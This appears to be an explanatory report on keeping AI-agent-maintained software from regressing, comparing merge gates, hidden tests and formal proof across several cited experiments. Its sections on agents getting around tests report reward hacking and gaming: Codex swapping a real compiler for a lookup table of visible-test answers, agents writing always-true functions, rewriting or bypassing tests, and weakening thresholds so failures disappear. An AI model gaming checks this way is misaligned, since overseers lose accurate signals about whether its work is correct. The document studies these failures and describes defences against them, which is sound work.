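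A test that gives different results on the same program weakens the gate even if it is usually right. If a test catches a faulty change in nine runs out of ten, and the author may run it up to five times and needs only one pass, the fault has a 41% chance of getting in. Forbidding retries would block many correct changes. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by accident once in 1,000 runs, a correct change passes the whole suite only 37% of the time. Beck acknowledges that running the code can't reliably reproduce subtle concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of several operations.

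A test may also give no result. In *The Contract Discovery Bottleneck*, Walger describes a testing program that recorded a failure when a test timed out, although the timeout did not show whether the feature worked. A gate should record such an outcome as unknown, but it can still block the change until the test finishes, which is the only way to preserve the guarantee.

The ratchet works when a team clarifies a requirement, but not when it reverses one. Walger wrote a specification in which a password-reset link may work only once. A reader asked what would happen if two requests with the same link arrived together. Both might find the link unused and succeed. Adding a test for this case makes the suite stricter and enforces the original intent better. But if the company later decides that a link should work twice, the old test is wrong and has to be removed, so progress under the old requirements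 can't be compared directly with progress under the new ones.

A merge gate cannot distinguish deleting an outdated test from deleting an inconvenient one. Walger therefore argues that an agent should be able to read the specification but not quietly redefine it when it becomes hard to satisfy. In practice, someone other than the code's author would have to approve any change that removes or relaxes a test, and the project would record the reason.

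Even when the first four conditions are met and the gate holds, the value of the tests depends on how independent the adversary is. Walger reports a case in which an agent wrote both a connector to another service and the tests for it. Both contained the same mistaken assumption about renewing login tokens, and nobody noticed until a customer's token expired during a live session. Putting the tests in a separate file or giving them to a separate agent does not help if the code and tests are still based on the same incomplete request.

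An agent that audits its own code may repeat the mistake it made when writing it. In one version of Luu's experiment, the prompt told agents to audit their code after writing it. Of 160 agents, 152 did so, and 151 reported finding a problem and changing something. Yet agents given this instruction did about as well overall as agents without it, often because the audit contained the same error as the code. The 42 runs in which the agent used a separate agent for the audit scored worse than the others, though Luu cautions that agents may have asked for help when they were already in difficulty. Sion and April's second instance of Claude, which worked from a precise specification, did catch more faults than the builder's own tests. The two results are compatible if an adversary's independence depends mainly on what it works from, and less on its being a separate agent.

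## Does progress stay monotonic in software that agents maintain?

Without a merge gate, agents that maintain software often break behaviour that used to work. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on 100 tasks, each of which was to redo a stretch of real development history in up to 20 rounds. The stretches averaged 233 days and 71 commits. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote a short list of requirements, and a second changed the code to meet them. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half.

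A small risk in each round is enough to produce such figures. If every round had a 7% chance of causing a regression, about 23% of 20-round tasks would avoid one.

Regressions also make later work harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from their own. Their completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. Two-thirds of those starting points already failed hidden tests of earlier changes, and only 1.9% of the runs that started from this failing code ended with every test passing. But when the agents' earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage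 disappeared.

This result supports using a merge gate, because the comparison keeps the task, the agent and the tests the same. A gate with those tests would have kept later changes from building on the faulty versions. However, most of the projects were small, and three changes may be too few to reveal slower kinds of decay. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a longer experiment in which agents built on their own code through 98 milestones and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

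### The Kitchen Loop's record

Roy ran the Kitchen Loop on two financial products from a company called Almanak. One is a toolkit for writing automated trading strategies on blockchains, and the other, Edge, scans market data for trading signals. Each iteration has up to six phases:

1. **Backlog:** an agent ranks the open tasks and adds new ones if there are too few.
2. **Ideate:** an agent tries to use the product as a customer would and records what breaks.
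3. **Triage:** an agent turns these findings into bug reports and removes duplicates.
4. **Execute:** agents fix the most urgent bugs, each in a separate copy of the code, and write tests for the fixes.
5. **Polish:** models from several companies review the changes, and the loop merges those that pass.
6. **Regress:** the loop runs the regression oracle, its fixed set of regression tests.

The toolkit's oracle runs example strategies on a local copy of a blockchain and checks that account balances change by exactly the right amounts. Edge's oracle checks the format, facts and timing of each signal. It also includes deliberately bad signals, called canaries, to test whether the checks catch them.

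By March 2026, Roy had completed more than 285 iterations and merged 1,094 changes, and the oracles had detected no regressions. Edge's factual check passed 76–91% of signals in the first ten iterations and 100% by the end, and the checks on format and timing also reached 100%. Subscriptions and computing for both products cost about $350 a month. The loop found some serious bugs. In one, the toolkit priced a token at its full value when it was trading about 19% lower, so normal sales would have failed.

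Roy states plainly that "zero regressions" covers only what the oracles can detect. Suppose one merged change in 100 caused a regression, or about 11 in total. An oracle that catches half of all regressions would have less than a 1% chance of missing every one, but an oracle that catches a tenth would miss them all about a third of the time. Roy doesn't report a detection rate for regressions in the code, and some details suggest that it was low at times:

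- The full set of toolkit tests ran only once a week. After each iteration, a shorter version tried one scenario per platform.
- A missing access key made the toolkit's example strategies useless as tests for about 20 iterations.
- A strategy that decided not to trade could count as a pass.
- Fixes to Edge went untested for at least five iterations because the loop was running an old copy of the code.

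People also found regressions themselves. When two changes conflicted, the model that combined them sometimes silently undid earlier work, and somebody had to notice and restore it. Roy says this was the most common reason people had to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with a record of no regressions in the ordinary sense.

The oracle runs after changes have been merged, so it isn't a strict merge gate either. By default, the loop pauses only after three failures in a row. Running the full tests before every merge would be safer but slow. They took about 90 minutes at the start and 150 minutes after 122 iterations, as the suite grew.

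Edge's pass rates rose partly because the loop changed what it measured. It excluded 18 signal-producing components that didn't work and stopped counting signals as failures when it couldn't verify them. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they raise the pass rate without improving any of the remaining signals. The canaries are better evidence, since the share that the checks caught in one group rose from a third to 100%. But that group had only five canaries, and the loop achieved this by adding rules for the patterns it had missed, so the checks might do worse on new examples.

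### Scenarios that the agents can't see

The software company StrongDM tries to stop agents from fitting their code to the tests by hiding some of the tests from them. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team, formed in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The agents made little progress without tests, but when they had tests they took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true". An agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code to match whatever the code does.

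The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, which developers keep out of training to test whether a model works on examples it hasn't seen. A language model judges each run of a scenario, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Jira, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

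A case from *SpecBench* shows what can happen without hidden tests. Codex was asked to write a C compiler, and an early version was a real one, with 7,900 lines, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version compiled nothing and instead looked up the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which Codex had produced using an existing compiler. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it because its visible score was 44 points higher.

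Showing agents more of the tests is not a reliable alternative. When the benchmark's researchers added visible tests that combined features, the shortfall on the hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 for a database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

Withholding tests gives agents less information about what is wrong, and the withheld scenarios become less independent if the team uses their failures to guide repairs. A satisfaction score can rise even when a scenario that used to work now fails, and with only 100 runs the score can change by several points by chance.

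McCarthy says that, since late 2024, long projects by agents have begun to "compound correctness rather than error", but gives no satisfaction scores or defect counts. StrongDM's website for the project lists its principles, techniques and products, but no results. The best outside evidence comes from Willison, who visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026). The team has since released about 32,000 lines of code for a system that stores agents' conversations. The demonstrations and code show that a small team can build working software this way, but not how often a new version breaks an old feature.

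The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that teams spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model fees. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the approach would be far less interesting at that price.

### The C compiler that stopped improving

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler in Rust. According to his *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could compile Linux, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including the torture suite for GCC, a long-established C compiler.

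Each agent picked a failing test and tried to make it pass. Because agents could spend hours running tests, Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could recognize a regression, but samples differed between agents.

This division of labour stopped working when the agents started compiling Linux, because it is one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. Carlini still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

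Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which automatically tests every change, and stricter rules to block changes that broke existing code. He then tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes still frequently broke something else. One remaining limitation involved the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs. Claude's version was more than 60 kilobytes, well over Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

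Carlini doesn't say how many faulty changes the new rules blocked or how many got through. If the rules blocked nearly all of them, the compiler doesn't get worse on its own tests but has almost stopped improving.

The tests also had a large gap. SpecBench later ran its own tests on the compiler, by then 186,000 lines long. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. GCC's torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so the agents' compiler could pass every test in it without rejecting any invalid programs.

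### Agents that get around the tests

Agents can pass a gate dishonestly by changing the tests, interfering with the software that runs them, or writing code that works only for the visible examples. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes all three in software tasks. Philipp's agents also tried to bypass weak checks in the SPARK project.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that *Truthgate* (2026) summarizes, measures cheating by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, and leading models often did. An honest agent would leave the faulty test failing, or stop and report it. The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) use problems from the same benchmark, with instructions that state this option and explicitly forbid agents to change or bypass the tests.

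These experiments show what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so the rates of cheating may not apply to ordinary projects. SpecBench, whose tasks are all possible, found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the shortfall came from features that didn't work together and from neglected edge cases.

A team can prevent the first two kinds of cheating by storing the tests and the software that runs them where the agent can't change them. Roy's loop does something similar for its evaluator. After each evaluation, it compares the product's files with the originals, and the evaluation fails if anything has changed. The drawback of locking the tests is that an agent can't correct a faulty one without asking someone. Preventing the third kind requires hidden tests, because locking the files wouldn't have stopped Codex's table of answers, which left every test intact.

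### Wrong and unstable tests

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a simple remedy for tests that expect the wrong answer. It adds one sentence instructing the agent to put the specification first, leave a contradictory test failing, and explain the conflict. In a real project, the gate must also be able to hold the change until somebody decides whether the test or the agent is right, since an agent may blame the test for its own mistake.

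Roy's loop had trouble with unstable tests. Language-model judges caught between zero and two of the canaries in each iteration and didn't become more consistent. Fixed rules then caught all of the canaries for more than 40 iterations. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but somebody has to add a new one for each new kind of mistake.

Tests can also fail because an outside service is down. Roy distinguishes these failures from regressions by rerunning the test on the version from before the change. If the old version fails too, the change didn't cause the failure. This takes a second run, and the result can be wrong if the service recovers between runs. Pan and colleagues ran their tests repeatedly and left out any task with inconsistent results. That works well for a benchmark, but a company can't drop a feature because it is hard to test.

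### Tests that ought to be retired

Pan and colleagues dealt with changed requirements by replaying the developers' own patches in order. If a later patch deliberately changed earlier behaviour, they retired the old tests from that point on. Without this step, an agent that followed its instructions would have seemed to cause a regression.

They could do this because they already knew what the developers had decided. In an ongoing project, an agent may make the decision without anyone noticing. One part of Edge looks for price differences between markets and originally reported only those that promised a profit of at least 1%. After it reported nothing in two runs, the loop lowered the limit to 0.1%, because differences in real markets were usually between 0.1% and 0.5%. Roy presents this as a repair, and it may have been one. But whether customers want to hear about such small profits is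 a question of intent, and lowering the limit also made an apparent failure go away.

Requiring a person to carefully approve every relaxed limit would add to the time people spend guiding the loop, which Roy estimates at 30 to 60 minutes a week when it runs smoothly. That time now goes mainly to choosing work and refining the specification.

### Adversaries that miss the same things

Many tests can all miss the same fault. One of Roy's agents built a service for trying out trading strategies on past data, and all 38 of its unit tests passed. But nobody had started the service and sent it a job. The service accepted every job and then failed, because the agent had never connected it to any data.

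Roy now requires the agent that wrote a feature to also write a test card listing exact commands and their expected results. The loop's fresh evaluator sees only this card. Roy uses a weak model as the evaluator because a stronger one might work out what an unclear card meant and hide the problem. This check would have exposed the broken service. But if the agent misunderstood the request, the card will repeat the misunderstanding.

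Using models from different companies helps less if they can influence each other. Roy examined 23 discussions about designs and code, nearly all between models from three companies. Every one ended in agreement, which Roy considers implausible, and none decided against building what was proposed. The models now give their first opinions before they see the others', and one of them has to argue against going ahead. Only about half the rounds of discussion produced anything useful.

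A check is more independent when it uses something that other people made for a different purpose. Carlini's agents had GCC, but a team building something new rarely has such a reference. StrongDM found a partial substitute when it built imitations of outside services. According to Willison, each imitation had to work with popular, publicly available software written for the real service, so if an agent misread the service's documentation, the error would probably show up.

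### Proofs that stop working

A gate that requires proofs can start rejecting a program that nobody has changed. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes SPARK memory-copying routines that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the latest version of the prover could not verify it. The prover searches for a proof each time it runs, and a new version searches differently, so some proofs become easier to find and others harder.

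Ochem expected the repairs to take several days of focused work, but an AI agent finished them in about an hour with a few hints from him. The code already included specifications for each routine and much of the reasoning behind the proofs, and the prover identified every step that no longer held. Ochem then had the agent simplify the proofs, which cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. This is a single case, and Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which develops SPARK, but the changes are public, so others can inspect them.

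A team could avoid the problem by staying on the old version of the prover, but it would miss improvements and bug fixes. In the summer of 2026, for example, Lean's developers fixed bugs that let Lean accept false statements.

Proofs also break when programmers reorganize code without changing what it does. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 altered versions of programs from the Lean benchmark VERINA, each proved in Lean to always give the same result as the original. They then checked whether the original proof of correctness, left unchanged, still worked for each new version.

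Some alterations moved all or part of a program into a separate helper function. After these changes, on average, only 4.3% of the proofs written by people and 13% to 27% of those written by three specialized models still worked. The proofs usually failed because they start by replacing the function's name with its definition, but the new definition only calls the helper, so the next step of the proof has nothing to work on.

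Most of these failures were easy to repair. Where the researchers had prepared a change to a single name in the proof, that change repaired 51 of 54 broken human proofs and 58 of 85 broken model proofs. The programs with human proofs were typically a single line long, so proofs about larger programs may need more work. But automated repair can be cheap. *ExVerus* (2026), which repairs failed proofs of Rust programs by looking for counterexamples, cost an average of $0.04 per task in its developers' tests.

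When a proof breaks, an agent may find it easier to weaken the specification or add an assumption than to repair the proof. Mandiga and Li ruled this out in their experiment by comparing fingerprints of the specification before and after each change, and by having Lean list the axioms behind every proof that still worked. A merge gate can run the same checks automatically, so a person has to step in only when the specification needs to change.

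## Which software calls for proof, for testing, or for both?

AI agents have made proofs much easier to write and repair, so fewer proofs now take too much work to be practical. The main disagreement is now about how much software can have a specification precise enough to be useful, and whether AI should write that specification.

### When a proof is worth its cost

In his economic case for proof, Kleppmann argues that most programs have never been proved correct because their bugs would probably cost less than the proof. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, for example, took about half a person-day per line of C. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay to prevent them.

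A proof pays for itself if:

```
expected losses prevented > cost of specification + cost of proof
```

At seL4's rate, proving a 10,000-line program would take 5,000 person-days, or $5 million at $1,000 a day. If the proof would prevent $1 million in losses, it wouldn't be worth buying. If agents cut the cost of the proof to $100,000, it would be worthwhile as long as the specification cost less than $900,000. But a developer who bears only a tenth of the losses would still lose money on it, so a customer or regulator would have to require it.

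Kleppmann accepts that the specification then becomes the hard part, but thinks writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. He would like to state the properties he wants, leave the program and proof to AI, and read the code as rarely as programmers now read a compiler's output. Investors are funding a similar idea. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, in The Indian Express, reports that Axiom, which is adapting its mathematical prover to check software, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Companies like Axiom have a financial interest in the prediction.

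### How CryptOpt finds fast code

Proof can also make programs faster, because a reliable checker allows an unreliable generator to try almost anything. CryptOpt, the tool that speeds up Fiat Cryptography's arithmetic, works like this:

1. Fiat Cryptography, which is itself verified, generates a reference program that computes the right function.
2. CryptOpt makes small random changes to a machine-level version, such as reordering its instructions.
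3. It times each new version on the processor that will run it and keeps the fastest.
4. A verified checker compares the winner with the reference and accepts it only if it can prove that they compute the same function.

The changes are supposed to preserve the program's behaviour, but the code that makes them could have bugs. A simplified example shows why the last step matters. The reference doubles the sum of *x* and *y*:

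```
reference:     t := x + y;  r := t + t
candidate A:   t := x + x;  r := y + y;  r := r + t
candidate B:   r := t + t;  t := x + y
```

Candidate B runs the reference's two instructions in the opposite order. It might be just as fast, but it returns twice whatever *t* held beforehand. A checker can detect this by running the programs on symbols instead of numbers. The reference gives 2(*x* + *y*) and candidate A gives 2*x* + 2*y*, which are equal for all inputs, even if the arithmetic wraps around. Candidate B gives an expression that contains neither *x* nor *y*, so the checker rejects it.

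No program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. CryptOpt's developers therefore designed the search and the checker together, intending the checker to recognise every valid program the search produces. A language model that suggested more inventive changes might need a more capable checker.

CryptOpt uses testing to measure speed and proof to establish correctness. A proof could not replace these measurements, because nobody has a good enough mathematical model of a modern processor, with its caches and speculative execution (starting work that it may later discard). The proof requires a reference program that defines the correct output for every input, and most software doesn't have one.

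### Software without a usable specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most software can't have a complete formal specification, however cheap proofs become. Galois is a company that does formal verification for clients, so it has little reason to exaggerate the obstacle. It lists five traits of the most useful specifications:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- They make the system easier to reason about.
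- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else.
- The system's designers and users agree on them.
- They change little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels tend to have these traits and are also the best-known successes of formal verification. Galois thinks that people could verify the whole of GCC with an unlimited budget, but that they wouldn't know where to start with a web browser, because nobody can define a browser formally.

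Galois's clients have documents they call specifications, ranging from two slides to 7,000 pages. When Galois finds that a system contradicts one, the client often replies that the difference doesn't matter or that the requirement changed six months ago. Asking clients to settle the details doesn't work well, since each answer raises another case they haven't thought about.

A test needs much less agreement, because a team can write one without deciding what the program should do on every other input. Galois describes a test case as a limited specification that is useful immediately. Will Wilson, chief executive of the testing company Antithesis, argues in Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026) that property-based testing suits far more software than people realise. Antithesis tests some of its own complex systems only this way, and it uses the method even for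 browser interfaces.

Wilson has a financial interest in this kind of testing because his company, Antithesis, sells it for AI-written code. The trading firm Jane Street, which interviewed him on its podcast, is a customer and led a $105 million funding round for the company (Antithesis, 2026). But he thinks that some problems call for proof, and that a function with a single 32-bit input should be tested on every possible value. There are about 4.3 billion values, so this takes 72 minutes at a million a second.

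According to Inc. Russia, Wilson's company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the code. The article doesn't describe the faults, so they may have been in the proved code's specification or in code that no proof covered. Wilson points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes.

Wilson's most interesting argument also applies to his own product. Tools that generate programs from formal specifications existed decades before language models, but he says hardly anyone used them because they behaved like "evil genies", producing programs that met the specification exactly but did something nobody wanted. Language models are more helpful because they have learned from people trying to be helpful, so they often guess what a request leaves out. But Wilson expects a model to behave more like the older tools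 when a strict check keeps rejecting its work, and he thinks stricter checks probably make this worse.

If he is right, strict checking is safest where every program that meets the specification is acceptable. CryptOpt can search aggressively because any program equivalent to the reference gives the right output. But an agent told to make a shop's website pass a list of checks can do so in many ways and still build a bad website. Wilson and his host, Ron Minsky, also worry that agents in such a loop will make the code's structure steadily worse. Minsky sees the C compiler by Carlini's agents as an example, because by the end improvements kept breaking other parts.

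### Letting AI write the specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security. A valid proof makes a program look finished, so people may stop looking for cases the specification omits. Proofcraft sells the expertise that automatic specifications would replace, but their warning is consistent with the experiments in which models proved many programs against incomplete specifications.

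Hillel Wayne's *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* suggests that the danger depends on who is using the model. About a year earlier, Wayne had argued that AI greatly increases what an expert can do in TLA+, a language for specifying system designs. By the later article, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", and the beginners' work he saw was poor. A beginner may see that the tool has accepted a draft without noticing, as an expert can, that it is missing an important property.

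Kleppmann also expects AI to help by translating between formal and everyday language. He acknowledges that subtleties could get lost, but calls this "a manageable risk". It is manageable only if somebody who understands the intent checks the result. That person needn't read formal notation, because a tool like TiCoder can show them examples to judge instead. But judging the examples takes knowledge of what the program should do, and for many programs the person who has that knowledge isn't a programmer.

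### What should decide the method

A proof adds most when the specification is much shorter than the code. The sorting specification has two lines, whether the program that meets it has ten lines or a thousand. A full specification of a web page, with the position and behaviour of every button, could be as long as the page's code and just as likely to contain mistakes.

The case for proof is also stronger for software that attackers target, because they can search for a rare input that makes the program fail and then use it repeatedly.

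How much harm a single failure does matters separately from how often failures happen. A team can correct a misspelt heading in minutes, but it can't recall a leaked encryption key or undo an injury. Where even one failure is unacceptable, testing alone would need an impractically long run without failures to give enough assurance.

Testing suits software whose requirements change often. Agents can often repair a proof after the code changes, but people have to reconsider the specification when the requirements change. Even successful proofs can slow a team down. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long. Tests need updating too, but a team can usually replace a few examples without having to re-prove a theorem about every input.

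Software that depends heavily on outside systems needs more testing. A proof has to assume how a bank's network or a web browser behaves, and only testing against the real system can show whether the assumption is right.

These considerations often conflict within one program. A payment service faces attackers and expensive failures, which favour proof, but it also depends on banks and on rules that change, which favour testing. The usual solution is to keep the part that needs proof small and separate from the parts that change.

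The table applies these factors to four kinds of software.

| Software | What to prove | What to test | Who should approve the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic routine | The right output for every input, with no memory errors | Published answers, other implementations, timing | A cryptographer who didn't write the code |
| File-format parser | No memory errors, limits on time and memory, correct reading of well-formed files | Damaged files, real files, agreement with other readers | The format's maintainers, and the product's owner for damaged files |
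| Payment service | The rules of the ledger | Retries, lost messages, banks' systems, fees | Whoever is responsible for the money, with a security specialist |
| Web interface | Usually nothing beyond type checking | What users do, in real browsers | The product's owner, after trials with users |

### A cryptographic routine

A cipher or hash function is the clearest case for proof. Its specification is short, published mathematics that rarely changes, attackers can choose its inputs, and it hardly depends on other systems. Tests against published answers and independently written programs are still necessary, because the team may have copied the standard wrongly into its specification. Timing tests check for delays that reveal secret keys.

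The approval should also cover how the routines fit together. Symbolic Software (2026) alleges serious flaws in software from Cryspen, which specialises in verified cryptography. One was in a library for encrypting messages to a public key, which could reuse a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. A correct cipher doesn't help if the surrounding code gives it the same nonce twice. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, but it says Cryspen's chief executive later merged its fixes by hand.

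If proving the fast version of a program is impractical, a team can prove a slow one correct and test the fast one against it, as Cedar's engineers did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a recent example, FlashProve, which produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It has a slow verifier in Lean, proved to accept only what the theorem allows, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test.

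The program that produces the evidence has no formal proof. This is less dangerous than leaving the verifier unproven, because the verifier should reject the result if the program makes a mistake. A mistake could still leak private data, however. Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand.

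### A file-format parser

A parser reads files that may come from anyone, so a team should prove that no file can make it read outside its memory, run forever or reserve an unreasonable amount of memory. None of these properties requires a full specification of the format. Proving the third property would have ruled out the fault in lean-zip that let a tiny file with an enormous stated size crash the program.

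How much more to prove depends on the format. For a simple format with a clear standard, the team can also prove that the parser extracts the right contents from every well-formed file. This is harder for PDF, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF in SafeDocs, a project for the American defence research agency DARPA, but the resulting specification didn't match how real PDF readers behave or settle how they should.

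Galois says developers make PDF readers try to repair faulty files because people blame the reader, not the program that made the file, when a PDF won't open. Each reader repairs files differently, so two of them may show different contents for the same file. Galois couldn't say whether most of the PDFs in a large collection were good or bad.

A team building a PDF reader therefore has to test it on a large collection of real files and compare it with other readers. A disagreement doesn't show which reader is wrong, so somebody has to decide how the product should treat such files. A browser might open as many as possible, while a program that checks legal documents might reject anything ambiguous.

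### A payment service

The core of a payment service is its ledger, which records how much each account holds. A simple transfer of an amount *m* might look like this:

```
x := balance[from]
y := balance[to]
balance[from] := x − m
balance[to]   := y + m
```

One account loses *m* and the other gains it, so the total should stay the same. A proof of this fails when the two accounts are the same. In that case *x* and *y* are equal, and the last line overwrites the balance set by the line before it. The account ends up with *x* + *m*, so anyone could create money by paying themselves.

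A property-based test that picks two accounts at random from a million would hit this case about once in a million tries. With only ten accounts to pick from, the test would hit it about once in ten. The test's author can choose the smaller range without foreseeing the exact fault, because small ranges make coincidences more likely.

A specification that only requires the service to preserve the total is too weak. A service that ignored every request would satisfy it, and so would one that took the money from the wrong person. The specification must also state how each account changes, that no account is overdrawn, that the account's owner authorised the payment, and that the service carries out each request at most once.

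Because the service depends on other systems, it needs a different kind of test. Suppose a bank accepts a payment but its confirmation gets lost. The service must find out whether the payment went through before it tries again. Such faults depend on the order of events, so they are hard to reproduce. Deterministic simulation runs the whole system on a simulated network with random failures and can replay any failed run exactly. Wilson used it at the database company FoundationDB before he founded Antithesis. The method can be slow, and results from Antithesis sometimes arrive the next day. Tests with the banks' real systems are still necessary, because the simulation may not copy them correctly.

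Engineers shouldn't approve a specification without a security specialist's review. On 18 April 2026, for example, an attacker took $292 million from the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO in a single transaction. According to Runtime Verification, which sells verification for this kind of software, the program that released the money did exactly what its designers intended. A proof that it matched its design would not have prevented the theft. The specialist should ask which messages can trigger a payment, and what happens if one of them is false.

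Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, expects the industry to settle on a small, machine-checked core that includes token accounting, with ordinary code around it. The same division suits other payment services. The code that handles fees, currencies and tax rules can change every month without changing the proof about the ledger, as long as all of that code moves money through the ledger.

### A web interface

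Web interfaces have almost none of the features that favour proof. Their requirements change often, their behaviour depends on browsers, and much of their quality is a matter of judgement. The Indian Express notes that right and wrong are harder to tell apart for something like a social media service than in mathematics. Most failures also do little harm and are easy to reverse.

Proof also brings practical difficulties here. Dafny can compile programs to JavaScript, the language of web pages, but the resulting code is bulky and slow, partly because it has to imitate Dafny's unlimited integers.

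Ordinary example-based tests work well for much of this software. Minsky is surprised by how much six examples can show about a moderately complicated program, especially in a language whose type system rules out many mistakes. Property-based tests can cover what the examples miss. For instance, a tool could click through an online shop at random and check after every step that the total equals the sum of the prices in the basket. Neither method shows whether people understand the page, so the product's owner should watch some people use it before approving the requirements.

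The server should enforce the rules about who may see what, because an attacker can bypass the web page and contact the server directly. Those rules are a good subject for proof. The page itself may also need stronger assurance if its failure could cause serious harm. For example, if a hospital uses a page to set drug doses, the page's calculations and limits deserve the same treatment as a ledger.

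### How aviation combines proof and testing

Civil aviation has had formal guidance on combining the two methods since 2011. Regulators accept a document called DO-178C as a basis for approving airborne software. It requires more checking for software whose failure would do more harm, and it normally expects developers to test the compiled program against its requirements and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some of those tests under certain conditions:

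- The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.
- The developers must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.
- If they analyse the source code, they must also show that the compiled program keeps the properties they proved. Otherwise, they have to test the compiled program for them.

Code coverage can't measure a proof, because a proof doesn't run any code. DO-333 therefore requires developers to show instead that they have fully verified each requirement and that the set of requirements is complete, with the right output specified for every input condition. They must also look for unintended data flows and for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. The search for extra code could expose a secret login password that opens every account, even if all the proofs about ordinary passwords were valid.

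Whatever developers have proved about flight software, they must still test it on the type of computer that will fly, because only that can show whether the software and hardware work together. A proof may establish that a controller calculates the right command, but the test can reveal that the command arrives too late or that a sensor sends its readings in a different format from the one in the model.
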